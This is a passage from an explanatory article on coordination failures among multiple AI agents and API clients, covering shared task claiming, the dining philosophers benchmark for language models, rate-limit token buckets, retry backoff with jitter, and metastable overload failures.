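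This worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let agents work on different bugs in different files.

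### Whether these games have a potential

Neither Lin nor Carlini tests for a potential, so the following analysis rests on assumptions about what the agents gain.

| | What an agent chooses | Is the cost common to all? | Do moves overlap? | Is a potential plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's shared file | which task to claim | roughly, if agents run the same model | not if the lock or write check works | yes |
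| Carlini's separate tests | which test to fix | roughly | claims don't, but edits do | yes, for claims |
| Carlini's kernel | how to fix the same bug | depends on what agents gain | yes | depends on what agents gain |

Suppose an agent values some tasks more than others and loses time when other agents work on the same one. If these gains and losses are the same for all agents, claiming tasks is a congestion game in which each agent uses one resource. Agents that take turns claiming tasks settle quickly, at least until one of them finishes a task and the game changes.

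However, the agents may settle into a poor equilibrium. If they all prefer easy tasks to hard ones, and easy tasks never run out, they reach an equilibrium when they all choose easy tasks. This fits the cautious behaviour Lin describes. Although the code keeps changing, this would not be a cycle.

The overwriting in Carlini's project has two possible explanations with different consequences.

- If each agent gains only when the shared tests pass, the number of passing tests is an exact potential. Once one fix works, nobody gains by replacing it. The agents overwrite each other only because they work at the same time from old copies of the code.
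- If each agent gains only when its own fix is in place, there is no equilibrium. The agent that wrote last is satisfied and the others want to write again, so even taking turns doesn't help.

Carlini doesn't report whether the same versions of a file kept returning, which might have distinguished the two.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini tightened the automatic tests to block commits that did this. If every accepted commit must keep all passing tests passing and make at least one more pass, the number of passing tests rises each time, and a project with 1,000 tests can accept at most 1,000 such commits. That number is in effect a potential for the project, whatever the agents' objectives. But merges must be tested one at a time, because two changes that each pass alone may fail together.

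### Deadlock, starvation and cycling

An unproductive group of agents may be cycling, deadlocked or starving one of its members. The dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, shows how these failures differ. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

| Failure | Example | Does anything change? | Does anyone eat? |
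|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | everyone holds the left fork and waits for the right | no | no |
| Cycling | everyone takes the left fork, puts it down and takes it again | yes | no |
| Starvation | two philosophers take turns so that the one between them never gets both forks | yes | yes, but not everyone |

A deadlock can be an equilibrium. In the dining philosophers problem, a philosopher who puts down a fork lets a neighbour eat but gains nothing immediately. The finite improvement property (FIP) guarantees only that play stops, so it doesn't prevent deadlock. Letting one agent move at a time doesn't help either if every agent prefers to keep waiting.

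The abandoned locks at Cursor had a similar effect, although the waiting was not circular. One agent held a lock that the others needed, and nothing forced it to release the lock. A lock that expires after a fixed time would let the others proceed, but it might also expire while its holder was still working.

### Language models as dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the five dining philosophers. At each step, a model could take the left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. In simultaneous mode all five chose at once, and in sequential mode one chose at a time. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 20 or 30 episodes per entry.

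| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Moving one at a time prevented deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed because it chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini. Its philosophers held on to single forks and did not eat.

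The benchmark counts an episode as deadlocked if, at the end of any step, all forks are taken and no philosopher has two, even if they might have released them on the next step. It also counts some episodes that ran out of time. The deadlock rates therefore don't distinguish a permanent deadlock from the start of a cycle.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often.

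| Change in simultaneous mode | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |

With only 20 episodes, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Three rounds of messages required four to five times as many model calls. Memory of the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

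Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones take their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them, as do 2 and 3. One of each pair gets no fork, so the five can't each hold one at the same time.

This rule prevents deadlock and performs best in the table, but it probably left two of the five philosophers without a meal. When two philosophers reach for the same fork, the benchmark gives it to the one with the lower number. Philosopher 0 therefore always beats philosopher 1 to their first fork, and philosopher 2 always beats philosopher 3. If we follow the rule for 30 steps and assume that each meal ties up the forks for one extra step, philosophers 0, 2 and 4 eat 6, 10 and 6 meals, and philosophers 1 and 3 eat none. The total of 22 meals matches the published throughput, and the fairness score also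 matches if it is scaled so that 0 means one philosopher eats everything.

### How a rate limit refuses requests

Agents that call a language model through a provider's interface share a rate limit even if they never touch the same file. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that its limits apply to a whole organisation, and OpenAI's *Error codes* makes the same point. The provider can refuse one agent's request because other agents have used up the quota.

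Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. These tokens are permits, not the word fragments that models process. In the simplest version, a bucket holds up to B permits and gains r permits per second, and each request uses one. If the bucket is empty, the provider refuses the request. The provider therefore admits at most B + rt requests over any t seconds. The same method can account for request size by requiring more permits for larger requests.

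A refused request returns error code 429, which names the limit and usually the number of seconds to wait. The agent doesn't learn how many other agents are waiting or when they will try again. It also can't treat all refusals alike, because Anthropic uses the same code in three situations:

- the organisation has exceeded its rate limit;
- its use has grown too fast, even if it is still below that limit;
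- it has reached its monthly spending cap, in which case retries may fail until the next month.

### Retrying on the same timer

Suppose ten agents share a quota of one request per second, the bucket holds only one permit, and all ten send a request at the same moment. The provider admits one and refuses the other nine, which wait and try again. The quota could serve all ten within nine seconds.

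| Rule after a refusal | Last agent served after | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits 1 second each time | 9 seconds | 55 |
| Everyone waits 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on | 511 seconds | 55 |
| Each picks a random second out of the next nine | usually 18 seconds or less | about 23 on average |

Doubling the wait after each refusal, called exponential backoff, reduces the load over time, but the agents still return together and only one gets through each time. With random delays, often called jitter, an average of about six of the nine get through in the first nine seconds. The rest each pick a random second from the next nine.

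Waiting one second each time is fastest here only because refused requests don't count towards the limit. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, unsuccessful requests do count towards its per-minute limits. Suppose the limit is 60 attempts in any 60 seconds, and ten agents each send one every second. They reach the limit in six seconds and stay above it by continuing to send at that rate, so no further request gets through until they slow down.

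Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. If an agent's chance of getting the next permit equals its share of all attempts, this is the bidding game from the section on shared capacity, with attempts as bids. Suppose a permit is worth 100 attempts to each of ten agents. At equilibrium, each agent makes nine attempts, so even if the agents settle, 89 of the 90 attempts are wasted. The game has a best-response potential when the agents' requests are equally urgent, but may not when urgency differs.

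### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original surge ends. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps.

Normal demand is 30 requests per step. When 20 requests are unanswered, retries add 5 per step, which brings the server exactly to its capacity of 35. If a surge leaves 100 unanswered, retries add 25 per step, so 55 requests arrive even after normal demand returns to 30. The server handles requests in order of arrival, so it has already answered the original by the time it reaches a retry. If it processes originals and retries in the proportion in which they arrive, it answers only about 19 new requests per step. The number of unanswered requests then grows by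 about 11 per step, which leads to more retries.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues assign one potential to the server and another to the clients, each measuring how far that part is from normal operation. A part's actions never raise its own potential, but they may raise the other's. The system can therefore fail to settle, even though each part would settle if the other behaved well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a failure requires a loop of parts, each able to disturb the next. In their example, the system recovers if clients use exponential backoff or the server answers original requests before retries. Limiting the number of retries isn't enough to rule out the failure.

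In another reported incident, the number of active servers at a commercial gaming platform kept oscillating. This resembles cycling more than a retry storm does, because in a retry storm the backlog just grows.

Such failures have caused long outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 cases at 11 organisations, drawn mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and operators most often recovered by reducing the load directly, such as by dropping requests. Because organisations publish reports mainly on serious incidents, the sample doesn't show how common these failures are. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, describes them as rare.

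ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that during a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, restarting systems overloaded the infrastructure they depended on because Google had not given them random delays (randomised backoff). Resolving the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes.

AI agents can add layers of retries, although groups of agents didn't cause these incidents. OpenAI's libraries retry some refused requests, and an agent's own program may retry on top of that. If a library, an agent and its supervisor each make three attempts, one task can produce 27 requests. Amazon Builders' Library gives an example in which five layers multiply the load by 243. It recommends retrying at only one layer and limiting retries with a client-side token bucket.

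### The cost of forcing agents to settle

Operators can make agents settle in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Design | What it provides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One mover at a time | decisions based on the current state | waiting, and abandoned locks |
| Central scheduler | no competition over who does what | a possible bottleneck, and errors that affect everyone |
| Fixed assignment | shares that don't depend on other agents' choices | unused capacity |
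| Randomised waiting | separation of identical agents | delay, with no firm deadline |

A central scheduler doesn't need to approve every step. Cursor added an agent to check and merge all changes but removed it after it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin found that requiring fully correct code before every commit also slowed the whole system. A small error could stop all progress, and many agents would try to fix it and interfere with each other. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady error rate and brief conflicts between agents. Lin suggests having an agent regularly clean up a copy of the code before release.

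A central scheduler for rate limits could be a queue that holds all the agents' requests and sends them as permits become available. This would avoid collisions, and serving requests in order would prevent starvation. But every agent would have to use the queue, and all of them would stop if it failed.

Fixed assignment can apply to machines or to quotas. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026) presents a talk on how Cursor gave each agent its own virtual machine, because agents on one machine compete for its resources. Separate copies of the code do not prevent this. When hundreds of Cursor's agents compiled code on the same machine, the disk became the bottleneck. For quotas, Anthropic lets an organisation cap each workspace (a subdivision of its account). If the organisation has 40,000 tokens per minute and caps one workspace at 30,000, the others can always use 10,000,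 plus whatever the first leaves unused. Splitting the quota into ten fixed, equal shares would prevent all interference, but a single busy agent could then use only a tenth of it.

Randomised waiting is the easiest to add, because agents don't need to communicate. It works best when agents collide only because they act at the same time. Like inertia, it can't settle a game that has no equilibrium. It can also be slow, as it was in the philosophers' game. Amazon Builders' Library describes a variant for scheduled jobs, in which each machine has its own fixed delay. This still spreads out the jobs, and any remaining overload follows a regular pattern that engineers can recognise.

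### What operators have not published

The accounts of the coding agents don't include the measurements needed to identify cycling. Those would have to show which version of the shared state each agent read, when it acted, and whether the same states recurred. Lin gives no figures for how long individual agents waited, how many writes were rejected, or how many changes agents later reversed. Carlini's public code history shows which tasks agents claimed, but rejected claims may not appear in it.

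The size of Cursor's system is unclear. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but he told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 ran at once during the browser project. Neither Cursor nor Carlini has published a controlled comparison of different coordination rules with the same model doing the same work.

Anthropic publishes its per-minute limits, but its documentation doesn't give the size of the bucket or the order in which the API admits competing requests. Without these details and a record of refusals for each agent, an organisation can't tell in advance whether its agents will share the quota evenly or some will rarely get through.
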